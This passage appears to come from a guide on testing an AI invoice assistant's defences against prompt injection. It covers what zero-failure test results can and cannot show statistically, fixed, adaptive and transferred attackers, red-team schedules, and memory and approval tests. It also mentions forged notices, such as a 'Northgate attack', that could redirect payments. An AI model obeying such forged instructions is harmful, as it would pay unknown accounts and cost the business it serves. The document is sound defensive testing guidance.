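Scripted tests of the payment and mail tools should have no failures. If the payment tool pays even one unknown account, the operator should fix the bug before release. Tests of the model need a different standard, because some attacks will succeed. The rate at which the model accepts forged instructions is mainly a warning signal. If it jumps from 3% to 20% after the vendor updates the model, the operator has to rely more on the other barriers.

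A small test with no failures is weak evidence that a defence works. After $n$ independent runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (at 95% confidence). Thirty clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of 10%, and it takes 300 to rule out anything above 1%. This limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test, and 300 copies of one forged notice amount to little more than a single test.

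The operator also has to choose which kinds of attacker to test against. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) distinguishes attackers who use a fixed text, attackers who refine their text against the defence in place, and attackers who reuse text that worked on another agent. For the invoice assistant, software can run a fixed set of attacks, including published ones that broke other systems, after every change to the prompt, the tools or the model. Refined attacks take the most work, because someone has to know the defences, see why each attempt failed and keep trying. The people doing this should include some who didn't build the defences. Ten scenarios with 150 attempts each come to 1,500 runs, so the operator might test refined attacks twice a year and whenever it changes the model.

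The two slow tests are the easiest to skip. The memory test needs sessions dated weeks apart, which the tester can create by changing the test system's clock. The approval test takes colleagues' time, and they may resent being tricked, so the company should tell them in advance that it runs such tests, but not when. The approval test is worth the trouble because the Northgate attack could still redirect a payment, but only if nobody makes the phone call.
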